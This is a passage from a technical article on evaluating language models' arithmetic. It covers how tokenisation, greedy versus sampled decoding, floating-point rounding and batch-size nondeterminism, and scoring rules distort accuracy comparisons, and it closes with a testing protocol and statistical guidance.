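Each of the two instruction-tuned models scored almost the same at every temperature, while the base model got about five fewer questions right out of 240 at temperature 1 than with greedy decoding. Grover concludes that instruction tuning makes a model robust to sampling. This is plausible, since an instruction-tuned model puts most of its probability on a short numerical answer, but Grover tested only one base model and its decline was small.

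The scoring is a bigger problem because Grover took the first whole number in each reply as the answer. If a model began by repeating the expression (45−12)×3+7, its answer would have been recorded as 45, even if it went on to reach the correct result of 106. OLMoE almost always added text to its answers, and Mixtral did so about 40% of the time, so both may have lost points this way. Qwen2.5-3B always replied with a bare number, which makes its result the most trustworthy of the three.

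Qwen's scores may have stayed flat because the model gave its answers, right and wrong, such high probability that sampling rarely changed them, or because sampling corrected some answers and made about as many others wrong. The averages would look the same either way. Grover reports percentages only for both kinds of problem combined, so there is no exact figure for arithmetic alone.

None of the larger arithmetic experiments by Singh and Strouse, Yang and colleagues, and Bie and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling on the same sums.

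The errors Singh and Strouse recorded suggest how greedy and sampled accuracy might compare. On the sums where GPT-3.5 was choosing one digit almost at random, both methods should score about 10%. With right-to-left grouping, the model made only a few errors, most of them near misses. Sampling would have corrected some of those but put far more right answers at risk, so greedy decoding would probably have scored higher. Sampling could score higher for a model that more often gives a wrong carry the highest probability.

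Measuring the difference between greedy and sampled accuracy would take little compute with an open model. By the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens gives very nearly the model's sampled accuracy on that sum at temperature 1, so no sampling is needed.

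## Why temperature zero does not guarantee repeatable results

Calculating a score from token probabilities, or from one greedy run, assumes that the model produces the same probabilities every time. They vary slightly because chips round their results, and the rounding can differ between runs. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, but a small change in the probabilities can still change which token is most probable.

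### How rounding can swap two tokens

Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant decimal digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart, and the chip rounds each result to the nearest one. In this range, the gaps are eight times smaller in FP16, another 16-bit format, and about 65,000 times smaller in the 32-bit format FP32.

Rounding makes the order of additions matter. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16:

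- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

In FP32, both orders give the same result.

A model's score for a token comes from a long series of sums, many with thousands of terms. To save time, the chip splits each sum into parts, adds up the parts simultaneously and combines the subtotals. Splitting a sum differently changes the order of the additions, so the token scores can change slightly. This rarely matters when one token is far ahead, but it can reverse the ranking of two tokens that are nearly tied.

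Yuan and colleagues show the probabilities at one such swap, where two greedy runs on the same question chose different words:

| Next token | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |

In the first run, the raw score of "know" exceeded that of "have" by 0.125, the natural logarithm of 49.75/43.91. In the second, the two were practically tied. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so a change of one rounding step in either score could explain the swap.

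After a swap, the two runs continue from different text, so the remaining steps of a long solution can differ. A direct answer to a sum has fewer tokens that could change, but one swap can make it wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 11,831,536 and the model gives 831 and 832 almost equal probability for the middle group. One run could then give the right answer and the next 11,832,536, the kind of carry error GPT-3.5 made.

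### Why batch size matters

When a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most models, repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data, the results match to the last bit. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, points out that the usual explanation, that GPUs do many calculations at once in no fixed order, therefore can't fully explain differences between runs at temperature zero.

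The lab attributes the varying results to changes in batch size. A server processes requests from several users together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy it is. The software splits its sums to suit the batch size, so the numbers for the same request can be added in a different order at busy times than at quiet ones. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still give different results in different batches. *Vosti* (2026) lists other shortcuts in serving software that can have a similar effect, including processing a long prompt in pieces and reusing stored results from earlier text.

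In *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, Chugh reports that the lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The 1,000 responses first diverged at token 103, where 992 continued one way and 8 another.

The lab then replaced the kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on the chip, with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer in all 1,000 runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this reduced throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, by about 61.5%, and that the team behind SGLang, an open-source serving program, later reduced the loss to about 34%. In that team's tests, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode but only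 one in deterministic mode.

Newer methods are designed to reduce the slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could slow down all the others in its batch, because they had to use the same slower kernels. In one test, throughput fell by 56%. *LLM-42* instead generates tokens at full speed, then checks them and redoes the ones that fail, but only for requests that need repeatable output. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast kernels and controls the size of the calculations they receive. It processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than the batch-invariant method and still gave repeatable output. All these fixes require control of the server, which an evaluator testing a commercial model over the internet doesn't have.

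### Greedy scores on twelve hardware set-ups

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the hardware changes greedy scores. They ran four models on two types of GPU (A100 and L40S), with two or four GPUs and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, which makes 12 combinations. They repeated all 12 in each number format. The table shows standard deviations across the 12 set-ups on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The figures for length are averages of each question's standard deviation:

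| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length in tokens, BF16 | Length, FP16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 points | 5.7 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 points | 6.0 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 1.3 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

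The largest spread, 9.2 points, is nearly three questions on a 30-question test. If a coin toss decided whether each answer was right, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points (√(0.25/30)). Under greedy decoding, this model's score therefore varied across hardware about as much as it would have with coin tosses, although 12 set-ups give only a rough estimate.

The reasoning models varied more, partly because their long replies contain more near ties. Their replies could also vary more in length because they had a limit of 32,768 tokens, while the other two models had a limit of 2,048. A swapped token might also affect whether a greedy reply gets stuck repeating itself, which would change its length and score.

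On the 500 problems of MATH-500, no model's accuracy had a standard deviation above 1.6 points. In BF16, however, R1-Distill-Qwen's 12 replies to the same question diverged in 99.6% of cases. Most of those differences must have left the final answer's correctness unchanged or cancelled out across the test. In FP32, this model's replies diverged on at most 6% of questions.

FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged.

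### Switching between BF16 and FP16

Two evaluators can each get repeatable results and still disagree if they use different number formats. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy replies in BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical replies, but 49% to 100% of replies differed between formats, depending on the model and the benchmark.

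Du and colleagues give the exact condition for a swap. Let v₁ be the token with the highest score z in one format, v a competing token, and Δz the change in a token's score when the format changes. Then v overtakes v₁ if

Δz(v) − Δz(v₁) > z(v₁) − z(v)

For example, suppose 831 scores 0.02 higher than 832. If the new format raises the score of 831 by 0.01 and that of 832 by 0.04, then 832 scores 0.01 higher.

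In tests with TinyLlama-1.1B on GSM8K, the gap between the top two tokens' scores mattered more than the size of the rounding errors. The rounding errors inside the network were about as large for replies that stayed the same as for those that diverged, but the gap was 0.039 where replies diverged and 5.733 at comparable points where they didn't. In 30 of the 59 diverging replies, the top two BF16 scores were exactly equal.

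Digits were over-represented eightfold among the swapped tokens. This matters for arithmetic because changing a digit is more likely to change the answer than changing a word. Switching Qwen2.5-3B from BF16 to FP16 changed whether 19 of 100 GSM8K answers were right. Nine became wrong and ten became right, so accuracy rose only from 27% to 28%.

That 19% is probably higher than it would be in normal use. Du and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-3B without its usual chat format and cut off its replies at 256 tokens. It scored far below the 71% and 84% it reached in other tests. Llama-3.2-3B, with its normal chat format, scored 66%, and only 2% of its answers changed between right and wrong.

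To reduce the differences, Du and colleagues recalculated only the network's output layer in FP32, and only when the top two scores were less than 0.001 apart. This happened at about 1% of steps. Here is how it compared with other methods for TinyLlama on GSM8K:

| Method | Replies identical in both formats | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 41% | None |
| Recalculate the output layer at near ties | 63% | Less than 4% more time |
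| Recalculate the output layer at every step | 60% | About 2.5 times the running time |
| Convert the 16-bit weights to FP32 before running | 88% | 38% more time, about twice the memory |
| Use FP32 throughout in both runs | 100% | About twice the memory |

Converting the weights is only a partial fix because they have already lost some precision in the 16-bit format, and BF16 and FP16 lose different amounts. Recalculating at near ties uses far fewer resources, but it stopped helping at batch sizes of 8 or more, and it raised agreement by only 3 points for Qwen2.5-3B on the same type of GPU. This method suits small local tests better than busy servers.

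### Which probabilities change most

Token probabilities also vary most between runs when the top tokens are nearly tied. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions 50 times in each setting, on single GPUs, with other randomly chosen questions in the batch. They tracked the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, while about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. Almost all the large variations were in probabilities between 10% and 90%.

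The softmax formula explains this pattern. Rounding changes the raw scores by similar amounts everywhere, but the effect on a token's probability depends on how close its score is to the others. With only two possible tokens, adding 0.1 to one token's score raises its probability from 50% to 52.5%, but from 99% to only 99.09%.

A model that is nearly certain of every digit should give the same greedy answer almost every time. Repeated runs are more likely to disagree on sums like the ones where GPT-3.5 seemed to guess a digit. Fu and colleagues did not test a fix, but they suggest estimating a model's sensitivity from the token probabilities of a single run. This would take little extra computation, because the model calculates these probabilities anyway.

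Fu and colleagues also found that variation grew with batch size, whereas Yuan and colleagues found slightly more variation with smaller batches. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Fu and colleagues changed the other questions in the batch, while Yuan and colleagues compared different hardware at each batch size. The effect of batch size in Yuan and colleagues' results was also small, and it was reversed for some models and benchmarks.

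### Models that reject or ignore the temperature setting

With many commercial models, an evaluator can't request greedy decoding at all. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tried to use temperature 0 with 205 models and found that 33 offered no temperature control:

- 27 OpenAI models, from the o-series and the GPT-5 family, reject the setting.
- Five Anthropic models, from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, either reject it or accept it and ignore it. For the second case, Dai and Fan cite Anthropic's migration documentation.
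- One Google model accepts it and ignores it.

Models that ignore the temperature setting are more likely to mislead evaluators than models that reject it, because they return no error message. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash ignore the setting, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 reject it. Another 25 models don't accept a seed, the starting number that makes a program's random draws repeatable. Evaluators who run an open model on their own hardware can set the temperature, seed, number format and batch size.

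Ni reported testing GPT-5.4 at temperature 0, which conflicts with Dai and Fan's finding that the model rejects a temperature setting, unless Ni had another way to control it. Bie and colleagues gave no temperature for their addition tests, but GPT-5 is also on the list of models that reject one. Its answers were therefore probably sampled randomly under OpenAI's own settings, which could account for some of its scattered carry errors.

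Dai and Fan also checked whether models without temperature control give less stable results. Their test measures how many identical items a model can count before it is wrong more often than right. They repeated this measurement five times for each of ten models. For the nine without temperature control, the standard deviation was between 0.7% and 6% of the model's original limit. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran at temperature 0 and varied most, at 7.2%, with limits of 370, 424, 407, 370 and 370. One model is too few for a general comparison, but it shows that a commercial model can give different results at temperature 0.

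### Variation from random sampling

Sampling adds variation even on hardware that gives the same results every time. Fixing the random seed removes this variation only if the probabilities also stay the same. Once a rounding difference changes one token, the remaining draws continue from a different text, and the run is in effect a new random sample.

When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers per AIME question at temperature 0.7, average accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.7 points across six set-ups. They attribute most of this variation to rounding. But with 480 answers, random sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points (√(0.25/480)), so rounding may have done little more than change which answers were sampled. Averaging more answers reduces both kinds of variation.

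Single sampled runs vary much more than runs at temperature zero. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds on three maths benchmarks and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was greatest on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions worth 3.3 points each, and AMC 2023, which has 40 questions worth 2.5 points each.

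The top of that range, 15 points, is hard to explain by seeds alone, because independent random answers can't produce an expected standard deviation above 9.1 points on 30 questions or 7.9 on 40. The figure may be the difference between a model's best and worst runs, or something other than the seed may have varied. But even 5 points is enough to hide most differences between similar models. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested several published methods for improving a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the gains on AIME fell within the original model's range of scores.

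They also ran the same models on five computer clusters and found that AIME scores differed by up to 8 points. Some of that difference could come from sampling, because an average of ten runs on 30 questions can still have a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured run-to-run variation beyond maths. It tested 12 models, and ten methods of prompting one model or searching through its answers, with 30 runs of each on six tasks. On questions that require combining several facts, the best method beat its closest competitor in only 77% of paired runs, and the best model beat its closest competitor in 88%. A single run of each could therefore have put the top two methods, or the top two models, in the wrong order.

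Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 didn't reliably reduce the spread of results across runs. This doesn't show how much rounding contributes, because some of the methods make random choices outside the model. In the Game of 24, where the task is to make 24 from four numbers, the search methods normally rely on the model's rating of partial solutions. Replacing that rating with an exact check did reduce the spread, and it also raised the average score.

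Potatmitis and colleagues found that differences between whole runs explained only about 1% of the variation in scores on individual questions. Individual answers could still have changed between runs, because a model's total stays the same if it gets one question right and another wrong in one run and the reverse in the next. Such changes are part of the quarter of the variation that the analysis left unexplained. They partly cancel out on a long test but can decide the result of a short one.

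## How to compare models fairly on arithmetic

More questions and more runs reduce random variation, but whether a model's tokeniser should count towards its score depends on what the comparison is for.

### Part of the system or a confound

For a company choosing a model to add up its invoices, the tokeniser is part of the product. Staff will paste in the numbers as they find them, and the company can't change the tokeniser. If it splits numbers in a way that causes errors, the company gets wrong totals, and a test that regrouped the digits first would hide the problem. The developer may also have chosen longer tokens to make the model cheaper to run, in which case the company gets the lower price as well as the errors.

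If a model trained with a new method also has a different tokeniser, the tokeniser is a confound, and a higher addition score may have nothing to do with the method. Adding commas to the numbers was enough to cut GPT-3.5's wrong answers from 22 to 2 out of 90, so most of its errors on sums without commas didn't come from an inability to add.

An evaluator can only partly remove the effect of tokenisation from a trained model's score. If Baeumel and colleagues are right that models with different number tokens have learned different tasks, then these models have no skill at addition that can be measured independently of their tokens. An evaluator can only measure how much the score changes when the input changes.

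A score based on probabilities doesn't avoid the problem either. The usual one is bits per byte, the number of bits a model needs to encode a text divided by the text's length in bytes. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) tested it on models that had learned nothing and gave every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 128,000, such a model needs about 17 bits per token. On a long number, that is 17 bits per digit with single-digit tokens but only 5.7 with three-digit tokens, so the model with three-digit tokens looks three times as good at predicting numbers.

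They also prove that no measure can meet three reasonable requirements at once: only the true probabilities get the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models get the same score. They therefore describe choosing a metric as choosing a research question.

### What researchers report

Readers of a paper can judge the comparison for themselves only if they know how the models split numbers, and the survey by Baeumel and colleagues found that few papers include this. They had picked out papers with "math", "numer", "number" or "arithmetic" in the title from four conferences (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and EACL), removed the irrelevant ones, and searched the remaining 120 for the word "token":

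| How the paper handled number tokens | Papers |
|---|---|
| Mentioned how its models split numbers | 11 |
| Compared single-digit with multi-digit models without mentioning the difference | 83 |
| Tested only one type, without giving a reason | 20 |
| Used models whose type the survey could not determine | 6 |

The survey covers mathematical reasoning in general, including word problems, whose numbers are mostly short. It also misses papers that test arithmetic without mentioning it in the title.

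Baeumel and colleagues want papers to state how a model tokenises numbers alongside its size, architecture and training data, which would take one sentence. They also want comparisons grouped by type of tokeniser where possible. Grouping would prevent some mistakes, but it would rule out comparisons that many people want, such as GPT-5 against Gemini 2.5. It would also remove only one confound, since models that split numbers the same way can still differ as widely as Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B did.

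### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokeniser

For *TokSuite*, researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere ran a smaller version of the experiment that Singh and Strouse had thought too expensive. They trained 14 models with about a billion parameters each, not counting the token vectors. Training each model took three to five days on eight GPUs.

All 14 models have the same architecture and were trained on documents from the same collection in the same order. They also started from the same random weights, and any token shared by two vocabularies began with the same vector in both models. The tokenisers came from existing models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.

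The test includes a small set of elementary maths questions in multiple-choice form. The *TokSuite* tables appear to have the headings for maths and science swapped in places, since the fractions under "STEM" fit 21 questions and another table lists two of the same scores under "Math". On that reading, these are the maths results:

| How the tokeniser splits numbers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Single digits | Qwen3 95%; Gemma 2, Phi-3 and Tekken 81%; Aya 67% |
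| Groups of up to three | GPT-4o 90%; Comma 86%; Llama 3.2 81% |
| No fixed rule | GPT-2 and BLOOM 81%; XGLM 71%; mBERT and TokenMonster 67% |
| Bytes | ByT5 71% |

Models with single-digit tokenisers got both the best score and one of the three joint worst, so these results show no sign of an advantage for single-digit tokenisation. But this is a weak test of arithmetic. The researchers kept only questions that more than 70% of the models got right, in order to study the effect of changing the wording. The questions were also multiple choice, so the models never had to write an answer.

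Writing numbers as words in the English questions, such as "fifteen" for 15, lowered accuracy by 35% on average and by at least 28% for every model. When the maths questions were translated into Farsi, the model with Gemma 2's tokeniser lost 53% of its accuracy, while the one with Aya's lost only 7%. Both tokenisers split numbers into single digits, so most of that difference must come from something else.

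The 14 tokenisers also differ in vocabulary size, the languages they cover and how they handle spaces, so the experiment isolates the effect of the tokeniser as a whole but not the effect of how it splits numbers.

### Equal tokens or equal text

Anyone who runs such an experiment has to decide what counts as equal training. The *TokSuite* models all trained on about 105 billion tokens, but a token holds more text in some vocabularies than in others. The model with ByT5's tokeniser trained on 100 gigabytes of text, compared with 279 gigabytes for the model with Comma's and 452 gigabytes for the model with Llama 3.2's.

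Training every model on the same number of tokens suits a developer with a fixed budget, because the cost of training depends largely on that number. A tokeniser that fits more text into the budget should get credit for doing so. *TokSuite* also points out that a model's performance depends heavily on how long it trains, so training on equal text would leave some models relatively undertrained or overtrained.

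Training models on equal text suits a researcher who wants to know what a model can learn from a given set of examples. In arithmetic, equal text can mean very different token counts. Including the plus and equals signs, the running example 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 takes 24 tokens in single digits and 11 in groups of three. If the training data consisted only of sums like this, a model with three-digit tokens would train on about 2.2 times as many sums as a model with single-digit tokens for the same number of tokens.

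*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* reports that, in small models trained from scratch, single-digit tokens consistently did better than three-digit ones but used the most tokens of all the methods compared. Whether single-digit tokens are better overall depends on whether the comparison counts the extra tokens against them.

To check their choice, the *TokSuite* team retrained four of the models on identical text. These are their maths scores, again assuming swapped headings:

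| Tokeniser | Tokens in the equal-text run | Correct, equal tokens | Correct, equal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 115 billion | 95% | 76% |
| Comma | 170 billion | 86% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 | 105 billion | 81% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 | 100 billion | 81% | 86% |

The model with Qwen3's tokeniser went from first to last even though it trained on about 10% more tokens the second time, so a lack of training can't explain the drop. The model with Llama's tokeniser had practically the same training budget in both runs but answered two more questions correctly in the second. With only 21 questions, these changes are probably mostly due to chance.

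Neither budget makes models equal in every respect. Meister trained the same 24-layer architecture with many tokenisers, using the same documents in the same order. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo, the models still ranged from 0.98 to 1.6 billion parameters, because every extra vocabulary entry needs its own vector.

Results from small models may not hold for large ones either. In *Beyond Text Compression*, Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025) trained models with six tokenisers on the same text at two sizes, about 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The choice of tokeniser made little difference to English tasks, and the ranking of tokenisers on multiple-choice questions at the small size did not reliably carry over to the large one. They didn't test arithmetic, where splitting digits should matter much more than it does in ordinary English.

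### Why one split for every model is not neutral

One way to equalise the input for models that are already trained is to give them all the same digit groups. In practice, these would have to be single digits. Nearly every model has tokens for the ten digits, but Qwen3 has no token for 302, so it can't receive that number as a group of three.

Qwen3 was trained on single digits, but they are unfamiliar to a model that normally processes longer tokens. Olmo 3 scored lower at addition when bars separated the digits, though on different problems, and splitting whole prompts into characters lowered models' average scores. A comparison on single digits would therefore test some models on unfamiliar input and others on their usual input.

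Commas have the opposite bias. They regroup the digits for a model with three-digit tokens, while a single-digit model just gets extra tokens.

Forcing models to split the input numbers the same way doesn't equalise their output, since models generally reply in their usual tokens. Altered input is still useful for comparing one model's scores with and without the change. If adding commas to the numbers raises a model's score by 20 points, its ordinary score understates how well it can add.

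### A protocol

The first step is to find out how each model splits the numbers in the test. Meister offers an automatic measure of how well a tokeniser's cuts match right-to-left groups of three. For 8302080, right-to-left grouping scores 1 and left-to-right grouping scores 0, because none of its cuts match. Splitting the number into single digits makes both correct cuts but adds four others, so it scores 0.5 even though it preserves every place value. Printing the tokens for a few numbers of each length is more informative than this score.

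The main settings are the input format, the decoding rule, whether the model may write out its working, and whether it may use tools such as a calculator or code. With three input formats and two options for each of the others, there are 24 combinations. Six are enough for most purposes:

| Run | Input | Decoding | Working | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Native | Developer's recommended sampling | Allowed | On |
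| 2 | Native | Developer's recommended sampling | Allowed | Off |
| 3 | Native | Developer's recommended sampling | None | Off |
| 4 | Native | Greedy | None | Off |
| 5 | Right-to-left threes | Greedy | None | Off |
| 6 | Single digits | Greedy | None | Off |

Run 1 is closest to ordinary use and the fairest basis for choosing a product. Run 2 measures what the model can do without a calculator. Runs 2 to 5 each change one setting from the run before, so the difference between neighbouring rows measures that setting's effect. Run 4 is the baseline for run 6.

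The table leaves out greedy decoding with long working because some reasoning models get stuck repeating themselves. If a commercial model doesn't allow greedy decoding, runs 5 and 6 can use the developer's settings, with run 3 as the baseline.

An evaluator can feed the altered tokens directly into an open model. With a commercial model, the evaluator has to use separators and include a few worked examples to show the format. Every run in which the model answers without showing its working should include these examples, including runs without separators. Otherwise, the evaluator can't distinguish the effect of the examples from that of the separators.

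Many models reason even when asked for "just the answer", so the evaluator should turn off any reasoning mode and limit the reply to the length of an answer. If a model always reasons, runs 3 to 6 don't apply to it, and its scores shouldn't appear in the same column as those of models that answered directly.

Evaluators should give every model the same sums. The set should include numbers of neighbouring lengths, such as 9, 10, 11 and 12 digits, which can reveal a three-digit cycle in accuracy. It should also include sums whose addends differ in length. Evaluators should record which answers have more digits than either addend, because GPT-3.5 mostly got those sums wrong.

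### An invented comparison

Model A uses single digits, and model B groups digits in threes from the left. Both take a test of 1,000 sums, 400 of which have an answer with an extra digit. These made-up scores omit run 3 for simplicity:

| Run | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Working and tools | 99% | 99% |
| 2: Working, no tools | 96% | 98% |
| 4: Direct answers, native input | 88% | 79% |
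| 5: Direct answers, right-to-left threes | 86% | 95% |
| 6: Direct answers, single digits | 88% | 64% |

An evaluator who ran only the native test would put A ahead by 9 points. Forcing single-digit tokens on both models would increase A's lead to 24 points, while adding commas would put B ahead by 9.

The breakdown of run 4 explains most of this. Suppose A scores 88% on both kinds of sum, while B scores 93% when the answer has no extra digit and 58% when it does. If 400 of the 1,000 sums have an extra digit, B's average is 0.6 × 93% + 0.4 × 58% = 79%. If only 100 did, B would average 89.5% and beat A without any change to the model or the input. B scores higher than A whenever fewer than one sum in seven has an extra digit.

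Model A is the better choice for someone who pastes in long plain numbers and wants an immediate answer. If both models can write out their working, they perform about equally well. A researcher interested in calculation might compare each model in its best format, where B scores 95% and A scores 88%.

If an evaluator tests each model in several formats and reports its best score, noise in the scores tends to make that figure overstate the model's accuracy. The evaluator should therefore choose each model's format on one set of sums and measure its accuracy on another.

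### Margins of error

GPT-3.5's 75.6% came from 68 correct answers to 90 sums. If those are a random sample of similar sums, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.756 × 0.244 / 90) ≈ 0.089

or about 9 points in either direction. Its accuracy on such sums could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 84%. With commas it got 88 of 90 right, for which a method better suited to scores near 100% (the Wilson interval) gives a range of about 92% to 99%. The effect of the commas is therefore much too large to be chance.

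GPT-4's lead on plain sums is less certain. It got 76 right and GPT-3.5 got 68, a gap of 8.9 percentage points. If we treat the two results as separate samples, the margin of error for the difference is 11.6 points, which is larger than the gap.

A paired test can do better when both models answer the same sums. It ignores the sums that both got right or both got wrong and looks only at the rest. Let n be the number of sums that only one model got right, and b the number of those won by the model with more. If the models were equally good, each of the n sums would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a result at least this lopsided would be

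p = 2 × [C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sums from n. If GPT-4 alone got eight sums right and GPT-3.5 alone got none, p would be 0.8%, which is strong evidence of a real difference. If the split was 20 to 12, the totals would be the same but p would be 22%. Papers should therefore publish results for each question as well as the totals.

The same test gives a p-value of at least 3.1% for the largest gap in the *TokSuite* maths scores, 20 right against 14. That would be modest evidence of a real difference if the researchers had planned to compare those two models, but 14 models make 91 pairs, and some pairs will show a gap that large by luck.

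Adding more sums to a test reduces the margin of error slowly. At an accuracy of 75%, a margin of 2 points requires about 1,800 sums, and a margin of 1 point requires about 7,200. Results by digit length need this many sums at each length to be equally precise.

Repeated samples can't replace more questions. Suppose a model always gets half of the 90 sums right and always fails the other half. Drawing eight answers to each gives 720 answers but no new information, and the margin of error stays at about 10 points. Treating the 720 answers as independent would wrongly shrink it to 3.7 points. The evaluator should average the samples for each question first and then compare the models question by question.

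These averages can fall between right and wrong, so the coin-toss test doesn't fit them well. *TokSuite* used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the size of each difference into account. It also calculated margins by bootstrapping, which here meant drawing 10,000 new sets of questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score for each.

A claim about tokenisers in general also needs repeated training runs, because a model retrained with a different random seed will score differently. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, provide a good example, though for language modelling rather than arithmetic. They compared 54 tokenisers and retrained the models for five of them with new seeds. For overall scores, they treated a gap as real only if it was at least about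 twice the standard deviation of the difference between two such runs. If addition scores vary across retraining runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, that threshold is about 5.5 points.

Meister and colleagues also grouped tokenisers that differed only in minor settings, since ten near-copies don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

Differences between training runs can be as large as the effect being studied. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that, for the models Meister trained for TokEval, scores on benchmarks including GSM8K varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenisers as between repeated runs. At 1.2 times, most of the variation between tokenisers would be noise.

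### Scoring traps

An answer can be right and still score zero. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on GSM8K and four other benchmarks and published the text pattern used to find numerical answers. It looks for "answer is", "equals" or an equals sign, followed by digits and an optional decimal part. It makes no allowance for commas:

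| Reply | Number captured |
|---|---|
| The answer is 11831536 | 11831536 |
| The answer is 11,831,536 | 11 |
| The answer is 11 831 536 | 11 |
| The answer is $11831536 | None |
| The answer is −42 | None |

Hakim's back-up rules might still extract the answers from the last two replies. The replies with commas or spaces are a bigger problem because the program finds a number and stops looking. Removing commas first fixes the second row but not the third. An equals sign in the middle of a solution can also make the program extract an intermediate result.

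Hakim checked 200 replies by hand and found that the program had extracted the right answer from 98.5% of them. That is reassuring for benchmarks with short numbers, but on eight-digit sums, the same matching pattern could cause every answer to be marked wrong just because the model writes numbers with commas.

Limits on reply length can also favour one tokeniser. Hakim allowed 512 tokens per reply. If a solution writes out two 60-digit numbers and their 61-digit sum three times, the digits alone take 543 tokens when each digit is its own token, which is over the limit, but only 183 when digits are grouped in threes. Evaluators should set the limit high enough that replies rarely reach it, and report how many did.

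Reply length may have affected Hakim's main finding too. On 13 of 300 GSM8K problems, small models did better than large ones. In a follow-up with seven models, the small ones were 13.1 points ahead on these problems, but when the prompt asked for a brief solution, the large ones led by 7.7 points. Hakim concludes that writing too much makes large models less accurate. However, the experiment used only problems on which large models had done badly, so some recovery was likely with any new prompt. Longer replies also give the scoring program more chances to pick up the wrong number. The reversal is a good reason to test models both with and without working, but it doesn't show that brief answers favour large models in general.

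Multiple-choice tests remove the need to find the answer in a model's output, but the number of tokens in each option can again affect the score. Schaeffer and Koyejo explain that the widely used program lm-evaluation-harness calculates the probability of each option and reports two scores. For "acc", it picks the option with the highest total log probability. For "acc_norm", it first divides each total by the number of characters in the option.

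An untrained model that assigns 17 bits to every token might be given the question 501 + 501, with the options 998 and 1002. With single-digit tokens, 998 takes 51 bits and 1002 takes 68. With left-to-right groups of three digits, 998 takes 17 bits and 1002, split into 100 and 2, takes 34. So "acc" favours the wrong answer under both tokenisers, just because it is shorter. Dividing by the number of characters makes the options equal for single digits, at 17 bits per character, but with groups of three 998 still has the advantage, at 5.7 bits per character against 8.5. A trained model can overcome this bias, but it is safer to offer options that all have the same number of tokens, or to have the model write the answer.

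Evaluation software also supplies a default for any setting the evaluator leaves out, such as the temperature, the token limit or the text that ends a reply. These defaults can change between versions, and a benchmark's own configuration may override them. Lotz and colleagues give the exact version of lm-evaluation-harness they used, which lets others look up its defaults. Saving the full settings from each run is even better, because they show the values actually used.

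### What to report

A paper or model card that compares arithmetic scores should include the following:

- **Purpose:** whether the comparison is between products in use or between models' ability to calculate.
- **Number tokens:** how each model splits numbers, with an example for each length, and whether that comes from a published tokeniser or from guesswork based on token counts.
- **Problems:** the operations, the number of problems at each length, how the numbers were drawn, and the share of answers with an extra digit.
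- **Prompt:** the full wording, any worked examples, and the separators used in both questions and answers.
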